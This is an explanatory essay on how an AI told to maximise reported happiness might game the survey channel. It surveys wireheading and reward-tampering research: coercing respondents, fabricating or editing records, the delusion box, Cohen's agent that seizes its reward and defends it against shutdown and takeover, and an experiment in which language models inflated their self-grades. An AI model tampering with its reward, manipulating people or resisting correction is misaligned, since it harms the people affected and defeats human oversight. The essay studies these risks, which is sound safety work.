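# What a powerful AI would do if told to maximise people's reported happiness

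## How a feeling becomes a score

Reported happiness is what people answer when asked how happy they are, or how satisfied they are with their lives. Only the person can feel the happiness itself, and economists and statisticians have no instrument to measure it, so they work with the reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reports in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) that by 2023 close to 90% of its members asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys.

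People have sometimes proposed happiness as a goal for artificial intelligence. In *Happiness maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls an early suggestion to train an AI to recognise pictures of smiling faces, use those pictures as its reward, and expect the mature system to value happiness. If statements replace smiles, the instruction becomes "make people's reported happiness as high as possible". What a powerful AI would do with that instruction depends on the steps between a feeling and a number, and there are more of them than one might think.

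### From experience to number

Suppose an interviewer telephones a nurse called Ana and asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Ana answers with a whole number from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends this wording to national statistics offices, and recommends using this question if a survey has space for only one on well-being. According to the accompanying notes for interviewers, the question is meant to capture Ana's considered judgement of her life, not her mood at that moment.

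Ana doesn't have a number ready for how she feels about her life. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes judging life satisfaction as mentally demanding. People probably form the judgement only when asked, so they may rely on their present mood or whatever comes to mind. An earlier question about her debts or a burglary can therefore lower Ana's answer even if her life hasn't changed, so the OECD wants the question placed near the start of a survey, after neutral items such as age. Wording matters too. The Cantril Ladder, another common 0-to-10 question, asks people to imagine a ladder running from their worst possible life to their best, and one study states its finding about that image in its title: *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*.

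Then Ana has to tell somebody her number. On average people give higher answers by telephone than face to face, and in several comparisons they gave lower ones on the web, though the gaps may be small. *Following Up Nonrespondents to an Online Weight Management Intervention* cites an experiment in which employees of a large company were randomly assigned to answer by telephone or on the web. They rated their health insurance at 7.32 on average by telephone and 6.88 on the web. A polite stranger on the telephone is a mild form of pressure. The severe form is coercion, which means using threats, pressure or bribes to make people give high answers while their experience stays the same or gets worse.

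The interviewer types Ana's 6 into a database. A typing error could turn it into a 9, or someone with access to the file could change it. Editing means changing answers after people have given them, or changing the software that records or adds them up. A record can also be fabricated, with no experience behind it, for example by a program that fills in questionnaires as if it were a person. Survey offices already worry about a milder version of this problem, in which a husband answers for his wife, and the OECD rules out such proxy answers.

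Next the statistics office combines the records. It needs a list of the people whose reports count, called a roster, and a formula that turns their reports into one number, called a scoring rule. The OECD suggests using the mean and leaving out missing answers. If five people report 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2, the mean is 6. If the person who reported 2 stops answering the phone, the mean rises to 7, although nobody's life has improved. Selection means raising the score by changing who is asked or who exists. Statisticians guard against accidental forms of it by insisting on representative samples.

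Finally, because the AI is a machine, the average has to reach it as a stored value or a signal. Anyone who can write to that value can set it to 10 without asking Ana or anyone else.

A little notation keeps these steps apart. Person i has happiness h_i. The report that reaches the record is r_i, and it depends on h_i and on everything else that affects the answer, x_i:

r_i = f(h_i, x_i)

Ana's mood, the interviewer's voice, a threat and a typing error all belong to x_i. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, use the name "reporting function" for the mapping from a person's inner state to the survey answer; f is that function with the outside influences written in. The score S is a function of the reports on the roster. With a mean and n people,

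S = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

Happiness affects S only through r_i. Someone who wants a higher S can raise h_i, but can also change x_i, the roster or the formula. The reporting channel is the whole process that turns an experience into a recorded score: the judgement, the answer, the record and the calculation.

It is an unattractive picture of a survey, and a somewhat unfair one, since in ordinary use the channel works tolerably well.

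### How well the answers track well-being

People who report high well-being smile more in company, and their friends, relatives and spouses independently rate them as happy. They are also less likely to kill themselves. Frey and Stutzer (2010) gather this evidence in *Happiness and Public Choice* and conclude that these reports contain real information about people's welfare.

A harder test is whether the numbers predict what people go on to do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used roughly 700,000 observations from surveys that followed the same people over several years in Britain, Germany and Australia. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether, by the next, those people had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single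 satisfaction number, which people make up on the spot, predicted the event better than a set of facts that included income, employment, education and family circumstances, though often by a small margin. For separations in Germany, the model with the satisfaction number explained 15.4% of the variation, and the model with the social and economic facts explained 15.1%.

The answers are noisy, though. In earlier studies that Kapteyn and colleagues cite, people answered the same questions again in a later round. The correlation between rounds was about 0.6 for a single life-satisfaction question and about 0.8 for the total score on a five-item questionnaire. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position.) Averaging over thousands of people largely cancels this random error, but it would not remove the effect of a deliberate effort to raise the score, which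 would push everyone's answers in the same direction.

People also use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 8. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measured these differences with questions whose true answer is the same for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Among about 3,350 online workers, some gave consistently higher numbers and some spread their answers over more of the scale. Adjusting for these habits and for random error reduced the measured inequality in well-being by more than half, but it barely changed the estimates of how life satisfaction varies with demographic traits. Barrington-Leigh (2024) adds that some respondents use only a few values on the scale, and that education helps to predict who does.

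The step from 3 to 4 may also differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in Britain and the United States to position the numbers 0 to 10 along a line with sliders, to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. On an index where 0 means even spacing and 1 means that a single gap takes up the entire scale, the average was about 0.17, which is mildly uneven. Even so, when they reanalysed the well-being research in leading economics journals, they found that about a quarter of the results would change sign under some plausible degree of unevenness. The OECD treats differences in scale use as something to adjust for rather than a reason to discard the data, which seems right for comparing large groups.

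All of this evidence comes from settings where hardly anyone had a reason to influence the answers. Frey and Stutzer expect the reports to become less reliable once they matter politically, because governments would have a motive to manipulate them and citizens a motive to misreport their happiness. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, holds that an observed statistical relationship tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. An AI ordered to raise r_i would put that kind of pressure on the relationship between h_i and r_i.

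### A survey, a button and an approval signal

"Reported happiness" could mean at least three different things in an AI's instructions, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

In the survey version, people answer a fixed question about their life as a whole, such as the OECD's, in an interview or on a web form. The survey may cover a sample or the whole population. Ana might answer once a year, and the AI would see an average some time after the events that affected it.

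With a button, people report their happiness without being asked. Each person carries a device and presses it when they feel happy, and the score is the number of presses. A dial that people keep set to their current level of happiness would work similarly, but the score would be an average. Each report describes a single moment and arrives immediately, and Ana can send as many as she likes unless the designers set a limit.

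An approval signal is a person's rating of a particular action or reply by the system, such as a thumbs up beneath a chatbot's answer. Ana is now rating the AI's work rather than describing her life, and she may not be describing her feelings at all. Her r_i therefore applies to one action as well as to one person, and a system could get excellent ratings from people whose lives are going badly. Companies already train language models on ratings of this kind.

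### Strong optimisers, and where their objectives come from

The system doing the maximising is assumed to be a strong optimiser, meaning one that can model the world well, plan far ahead and act widely. For each plan it can find, it predicts the possible values of S and weights them by their probability. It then carries out the plan with the highest expected S. This is an idealisation, which real systems approach to different degrees.

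A stronger optimiser can choose from a wider set of plans. A weak system might only be able to choose which of ten cheerful messages to send to Ana. The message that most raises her report will probably do so by cheering her up, because the system has few other ways to raise it. A strong optimiser's options include better hospitals and shorter working hours, but also plans that act on every other link in the reporting channel. It ranks all of these plans by expected S, regardless of how they raise it.

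The AI Safety Book's section *Happiness* warns that a powerful AI told to increase happiness itself might wirehead humanity, which means directly stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. Wireheading would at least change what people feel. An AI told to maximise reported happiness could also do this, or it could raise the reports without changing h_i.

The description so far assumes that the system aims at S. That assumption is safest when programmers write the formula for S into the code and the system evaluates each plan by computing it. Most of today's prominent AI systems are instead trained. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system's many internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The finished system need not contain any code that states the score. If it has a stable aim, that aim could be S, h_i, or something that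 merely accompanied high scores during training.

A designer could combine the two arrangements. The AI Safety Book describes a model that learned from people's ratings to estimate how pleasant or unpleasant any described situation would be. In one example, a runaway train is heading for three people, and pulling a lever would make it hit one person instead. The model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and leaving it alone at −7.9. A designer could make that estimate another system's objective. The second system would then be aiming at a prediction of human ratings, which is one step further from the people affected than the ratings themselves.

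Suppose a system capable of strong optimisation receives S as its objective, by either route. It could raise S by raising h_i, or in many other ways through the reporting channel. Which would it choose, and would it still be pursuing S?

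## The view that it would take control of the reports

The most pessimistic answer is that a powerful AI would take control of what is recorded as people's reported happiness. Its score would then no longer depend on how people feel.

People who hold this view mostly write about reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions, receives observations and a number called the reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. If S reaches the AI as its reward, their arguments apply to it directly. When an agent takes control of its own reward signal, they call it wireheading or reward tampering. The AI Safety Book warns that the AI would wirehead people, but in this literature the AI wireheads itself. The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments of the 1950s, which Hibbard (2015) recounts in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. Rats with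 wires in the reward centres of their brains could press a lever to send current through the wires, and they preferred pressing it to eating.

### Threatening the teachers, or replacing them

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so researchers use AIXI to reason about the limits of intelligence.

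Near the end of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter remarks that sufficiently intelligent agents rewarded by people may raise their rewards "by psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by threatening them". He repeated the remark in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, rather than a fault of AIXI in particular, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. Ana is one of the teachers in the survey, so Hutter's remark amounts to a prediction that the AI may coerce her.

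Hutter was less worried about an agent tampering with the reward signal. He thought that if AIXI had no people to manipulate, it might hack into its reward feedback but would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking would be unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He covers all of this in one paragraph and proves none of it. His argument about manipulating people depends mainly on the agent being much better at influencing its teachers than they are at noticing.

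Others expected the AI to take control of the reward signal. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued more generally that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises his conclusion that such agents will alter their environments to get reward, whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted.

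People like Ana are an unreliable source of reward because they have bad days, move house and sometimes ignore the phone. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* describes Dewey's argument that an agent dependent on human users for reward will try to replace them with a mechanism that provides it more reliably. In the survey, that would mean fabricating answers, with a program answering 10 in Ana's place. Dewey's conclusion depends most on the premise that the agent's goal is the reward itself. Some researchers deny that this is true of trained systems.

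Hibbard distinguishes between an agent that corrupts the people who give the reward and one that leaves them alone and deceives its own sensors. He adds that an agent might make existing people easier to please, or create new people who are. Humans are part of the agent's environment, and an agent that can improve their surroundings may also be able to change the humans themselves.

### The delusion box

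*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which Ring and Orseau presented at the same 2011 conference as Dewey, treats the second route formally. It imagines a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses and alters each observation in whatever way the agent has programmed. Write access to the survey database would be a delusion box. The true mean might be 6, but the agent would receive a 10 because it had set the database to return 10.

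Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent does so for an obvious reason: its reward is one of its inputs, and the box can set that input to the maximum of 1. The agent may not be certain that a box exists, so they worked out how confident it would have to be. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and let r, with no subscript, be the average reward it would earn by honest work in a world that has one. Then

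value of using the box ≥ P × 1

value of honest work ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

Using the box is better when P > P × r + 1 − P, which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r). If the mean answer is 6 out of 10, r is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.71. These figures assume that a failed attempt to use the box is worth nothing and that honest work in a world without a box is worth the full 1. Both assumptions favour honest work, but an agent that is 75% sure it can rewrite the results will still try to.

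A second agent has a goal that it needs to reach only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the goal is to observe a mean of 9, the box can supply that observation immediately. Suppose using the box takes one step and making real improvements takes ten. By Ring and Orseau's formula, this agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 512. Another agent earns its score by predicting its next input correctly, so it programs the box to produce monotonous input, which is easy to predict.

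Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It scores well when its observations rule out possible worlds, which observations it wrote itself can't do. Ring and Orseau suggest that a general AI should be of this type. Such an agent would at least look at the real survey, though an agent built to learn everything about us isn't obviously safe either.

The argument depends on where the score comes from. Ring and Orseau's agents all compute their utility from their own observations, so an agent that controls its observations controls its utility. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead. The survey AI as described so far is vulnerable because it receives the mean as a stored value or a signal.

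Ring and Orseau also argued that hacking its reward would leave the agent concerned only with survival, whereas Hutter had guessed that concern for survival would keep AIXI from hacking its reward. They let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, the only danger is that the environment replaces the agent with a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The intact agent already receives 1 at every step from the box, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. Unlike a human addict, the agent can still reason and still receives information about the world.

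*Model-based Utility Functions* points out that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments". Later works repeated the conclusion anyway. Hutter had expected AIXI to resist, but in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), he and Tom Everitt introduce their proposed alternative by saying that reinforcement-learning agents are "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor". *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, includes a wireheading example and describes the behaviour as "almost by definition" the most rational way to maximise reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". These later works restate or illustrate the result but add little independent support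 for it.

### Two explanations of the same reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had learned about the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne tried to explain why an agent would come to think it could intercept its reward. Cohen went through the argument at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

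Cohen begins by supposing that the designers have a magic box whose screen shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is. The number is always right, so bad measurement can't explain what follows. The designers point a camera at the screen, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Without the magic, the set-up is close to a happiness survey. Cohen suggests that the ultimate example of reinforcement learning is a person at a computer entering how happy they are with the world, and an AI trying to make the world better according to that person.

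The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so it gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out treating the hypothesis its designers intended as vastly more plausible than the alternatives.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them.
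5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward, which in Cohen's view probably means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent at any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first assumption, the agent forms hypotheses about what its reward depends on, and at least two fit everything it has observed. The "distal" hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the screen, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the screen and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal, so past data favours neither hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity" in the data about the agent's goal.

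In the survey, the distal hypothesis is that the AI earns reward when people are satisfied, and the proximal one is that it earns reward when the database contains high numbers. If the whole training history consists of honest records, both hypotheses predict it perfectly.

The two hypotheses lead to very different plans, though, so an agent with a long future has good reason to find out which is right. (If it cared only about its next five rewards and thought one hypothesis a billion times more likely, it wouldn't bother.) An easy test is to put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the screen and the camera, and see which number arrives as reward. For the survey, the agent could change Ana's 6 to a 9 and watch the mean. The reward matches the paper or the altered record, which refutes the distal hypothesis.

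No experiment can show the reward following the world when the signal differs from it, because the reward has to arrive through some physical signal. An agent can alter that signal while the world stays as it is. Cohen therefore dislikes the phrase "specification gaming", a common name for agents exploiting badly written objectives, because it suggests that a more careful specification would have solved the problem.

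The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, and Cohen accepts that it fails for some systems. A chess program could in principle consider two hypotheses: that its reward comes from winning, or that it comes from a computer on Earth that registers a win. Winning is by far the simpler explanation, because the program has no other need to model a planet or a computer. It would also be hard to test between the two hypotheses by moving pawns. But an AI that runs a national survey already has to understand databases, software and interviewers to do its job, so the proximal hypothesis adds almost no complexity.

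An AI told to maximise reported happiness also has less to discover than Cohen's agent. Its designers asked for high reports, so it doesn't need to learn that a report can differ from a feeling. It might still have to choose whether to maximise the answer Ana gives, the record of that answer or the value in memory, and the same kind of experiment would move it from the first towards the last.

### Protecting a perfect score

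Cohen and colleagues conclude that an AI that has set its own score to the maximum would still have more to do. It maximises reward over the future, and the arrangement that gives it the maximum score could break down.

People are the first threat to the AI's control of the survey, because the statistics office will switch the AI off if it notices the edits. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI counts rewards over the next 100 years, and that it gets 0.8 a year from honest work and 1 a year from controlling the survey. Honest work is then worth 80 in total. If the AI has a 1% chance each year of losing control for good, control is worth only about 63, and the AI does better by being honest. If it can first cut that risk to 0.1% a year, control is worth about 95, and at 0.01% it is worth 99.5.

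Taking control of the reports without protecting that control can therefore be a poor plan. When interviewers ask Cohen why the agent wouldn't just overwrite a memory cell instead of conquering the planet, he replies that it might well overwrite the cell, but it would also have to stop anybody from changing it back. He doubts that the argument applies to moderately capable agents, since people would shut them down as soon as they did anything that looked bad. So good behaviour from a weaker system is poor evidence about how a stronger one with the same aim would behave, because both could be choosing whichever plan brings more reward.

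The agent's chance of keeping maximal reward also never reaches 100%. Each reduction in the risk is worth less than the last, but it is still worth something, and the agent as described has no other use for its resources. Cohen thinks that if the chance of losing maximal reward at some point in the next million years were one in a million, the agent would still act to reduce it to one in ten million, for example by building defences against comets. People feel it is wasteful to spend so much energy on such a remote danger, but he says it's unclear how to build that feeling into an agent.

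The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates the argument with an agent whose camera detects smiles, much like the early proposal that Yudkowsky recalled. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. It might then eliminate any real person who could take the photograph down. Because it can always use more energy to make its sensors safer, it competes with people for the energy they need to grow food. Whether it wins depends on the fifth and sixth assumptions, that a way to win exists and that the agent is better at finding it than people are at preventing it.

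Using other AIs as guards may not help. Cohen argues that if the guards also maximise reward, the strongest agent can offer them a helper program that takes control and secures maximal reward for all the agents, and they have no reason to refuse. The interviewers propose giving two agents opposite goals, so that one gains whenever the other loses. Cohen thinks this would be unstable, since either might eventually gain an edge and use it. The interviewers also object that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen grants that it is very hard, so the fifth assumption rests on a guess about what a much greater intelligence could do.

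A long time horizon matters as much as any of the numbered assumptions. An agent that cared only about the next hour of reward would have little reason to protect its control over the reward against future interference, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way. A designer who asks the survey AI for the highest possible reports "from now on" gives it a long horizon.

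### The algebra, and a test on two small models

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short formal version of the case for manipulation. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action, the manipulation, is available in every situation and always yields a reward of 1, and that honest work yields at most r on average, with r below 1. Each round's reward counts γ times as much as the previous round's, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

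An agent that manipulates in every round collects

V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No plan can beat V, because no round can pay more than 1. Now let the agent work honestly for one round and then do whatever is best. It gets at most r in that round and at most V from the next round on, which is worth γV today. Compare the two:

manipulate now: 1 + γV

work honestly now: at most r + γV

difference: at least 1 − r

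Since r is below 1, the difference is positive, and manipulation wins for every permitted value of γ.

Suppose the government could raise the mean answer to at most 8 out of 10 by honest effort, so that r = 0.8. Some people are always ill or grieving, so an honest 10 out of 10 is hardly possible. Each honest round gives the AI at least 0.2 less reward than a manipulated one. With γ = 0.9, permanent manipulation is worth 10 and permanent honesty at most 8. A single honest round followed by manipulation is worth at most 9.8, so the AI would not delay taking over the survey by even one round.

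The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions, mainly the requirement that manipulation stays available and keeps yielding the maximum reward in every situation. Few people would have disputed that an action that always yields the maximum beats one that doesn't. If the statistics office switches the AI off after the first false record, the requirement isn't met and the conclusion doesn't follow. Cohen's fortress is one way to meet this requirement.

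Africa and Ting then tested whether training would push real models towards such a shortcut. They used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In each round, the model gave an answer and received a reward, and an algorithm adjusted the model towards answers that had earned more than its recent average reward.

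The runs differed in where the reward came from. In the Control condition, it was an outside score for the model's answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward, which still came from outside. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

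On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The model had learned to give itself top marks and mostly stopped summarising. The effect was much smaller for film reviews, where the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.20, compared with about 0.92 for summaries. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can inflate its grades while still doing the task.

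Even in the Honest condition, where the models gained nothing by inflating their grades, their grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55. So more than half of the gap in the Selfgrade condition could be ordinary overconfidence, and the incentive accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. Some of the overconfidence may also come from the outside score, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a low mark to a good summary that uses different words.

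Africa and Ting acknowledge that they studied only two models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. Larger models might resist inflating their grades, or inflate them more subtly. They also warn that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

The experiment supports one step in the argument about the survey AI, that when a system can write its own score, training can teach it to write a high one, even without long-range planning. But the experimenters gave the models the power to grade themselves, and neither model had to discover the reporting channel, experiment on it or defend it against anyone. Those steps, which make taking control of the channel dangerous in Cohen and colleagues' account, are still supported only by argument.

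## The view that it would understand what was meant

An AI clever enough to take over a national survey would presumably also know that nobody wanted it to. Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore used this point to argue that the usual disaster stories contradict themselves, because they depend on a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what people meant. Hibbard, whose later work on agents that corrupt their source of reward is discussed above, was defending his own proposal.

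### Machines that learn to love people

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Laws are ambiguous, and he pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted instead to give the machines emotions, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

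Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they weren't. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions would count as rewards too. In this plan, Ana's face replaces her survey answer and a trained recogniser replaces the interviewer. The early suggestion about smiling faces that Yudkowsky recalled looks like a simplified version of this plan.

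Hibbard saw straight away that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested modelling its values on a mother who cares about each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed, but he gave no formula for this.

### Tiny smiling faces

By 2003 Yudkowsky was objecting that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the plan would appear to work until the AI was able to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied in an e-mail headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that any real intelligence builds a model of the world, and that this model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He said that babies love their mothers for warmth and milk, and that a much richer attachment grows from that. He himself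 was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The man in the example presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound. A machine rewarded only for the sound would have no reason to prefer her to the tape. Simple rewards can lead to richer motives in human children, but that doesn't show they would do so in a machine.

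The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter on the risks of AI. He quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the scenario assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

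Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell them apart. But in an e-mail of 12 June 2006, headed *Re: Two draft papers*, he argued that telling them apart is different from sorting them as Hibbard would like. Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel shows that they differ, but nothing in either picture shows whether it should count as happiness.

In *Magical Categories*, an essay about the dispute, Yudkowsky counts the ways a concept could classify images. A 256 by 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept of "smile" divides those images into smiles and everything else, and there are 2^(2^65,536) possible ways to divide them.

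An image of four black-or-white pixels has 16 possible versions, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort those versions into two groups. If a trainer labels ten of the 16, there are still 2^6, or 64, ways to sort the full set that agree with every label. How the learner generalises determines which of the 64 it adopts, and extra computing power doesn't make it adopt the one the trainer had in mind.

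Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story he admits may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

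On 15 June 2006 Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on agreeing with each other about categories. He argued that if an AI learning a category were rewarded for agreeing with humans, a sufficiently intelligent one would learn the human consensus and would then "know what we mean". This is a good answer to the objection that there are enormously many possible concepts, since human children face the same number and mostly end up with compatible ones.

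The consensus is weaker for cases nobody has met before. *Magical Categories* gives the example of an AI that has studied pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. It couldn't work out from the pictures whether switching off a life-support machine is murder, because no Greek had needed to think about that. An AI able to redesign bodies and brains would keep producing such cases.

The essay also contains an objection that applies even if the AI classifies smiles correctly. Suppose the AI learns exactly which expressions Hibbard would call a smile. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky expects it to wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Hibbard's charge of contradiction doesn't apply here, because the AI has understood "smile" perfectly. Similarly, if Ana reports a happiness of 10 under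 threat, she has still reported a 10, and the AI can count it without misunderstanding anything.

### What people say they want

Hibbard had meanwhile changed his design, and in an e-mail of 7 June 2006 he withdrew the idea of building the recogniser in permanently. In a 2004 version, one learning process would keep updating the AI's idea of who is human and who is happy, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed. A second process would learn how to behave and would be rewarded for those people's happiness.

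He also set conditions for a fair test of his idea. The AI should recognise emotions as accurately as any person and keep relearning how to do so. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and combine people's happiness in a way that gives no reward for merely changing the number of people. It should model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect each other's happiness.

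Some of these repairs work. In the earlier example of five people, losing the one who reported 2 raised the mean from 6 to 7. If that person dies but stays on the roster with a score of 0, the mean falls to 5.6.

Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same flaw as the old one. The AI could get agreement from tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", just as it could have got smiles from tiny faces. He dismissed the six conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". That is unfair to the rule about the dead, but none of the conditions stops the AI from changing what makes people happy.

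Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised the possibility that the AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June 2006 that the AI should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction, and that most people wouldn't recognise satisfaction in somebody whose pleasure centres were permanently on. Powell could see that people wouldn't want this, so Hibbard asked why an AI with an equally good model of people would do it. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions, so the AI would take it into account.

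Suppose it does, and Ana's protests lower the score. If the AI leaves her alone, she will answer 6 every year for the next 40 years, for a total of 240. If it alters her brain against her will, she will answer 0 in the first year and 10 in each of the other 39 years, for a total of 390. Her objection lowers the total by 6 points, and the alteration raises it by 156. What people say they want restrains this AI only as far as it changes the total, and the AI can change what they will say later.

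Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), he says that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He describes this as an instance of the problem that Hutter and Dewey had found in reinforcement learning, and says that a newer paper of his supersedes the whole idea. He still calls the claim about smiley faces an error, and adds that his admission of the "true error" has made it moot.

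That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, although it puts Hibbard closer to Yudkowsky's conclusion than the note's tone suggests. The AI in the note knows what life satisfaction is and recognises people correctly. It changes them because it gets more reward from people who are easy to satisfy.

### The nanny with a dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) turns the charge of contradiction into a general argument. He criticises a remark by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He also criticises a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, in which a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observes that we would question the sanity of a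 person who seriously proposed this, and he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes the same thing superintelligent.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have unclear edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When people protest against the drip and the programmers explain that they never meant this, the AI has strong evidence that its reasoning from "make people happy" to the drip has gone wrong.
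3. An AI that goes ahead anyway is treating its own conclusion as beyond error. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. No coherent intelligence could know that it is fallible and also act as if it weren't. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

Loosemore blames the mistake on picturing AI as a logic engine that has explicit goal statements and scores how good each outcome is. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Such a system would have no single goal statement that could go wrong. He says there are no general intelligences of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people have minds of the kind he prefers. People do show that a mind of this sort can be intelligent, but not all of them treat each other well.

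As a safeguard, he also proposes code that compares what the AI is trying to do with what the programmers say they intended. The AI would have to ask them before starting on the drip, and it would drop the plan when they said no.

### Knowing and caring

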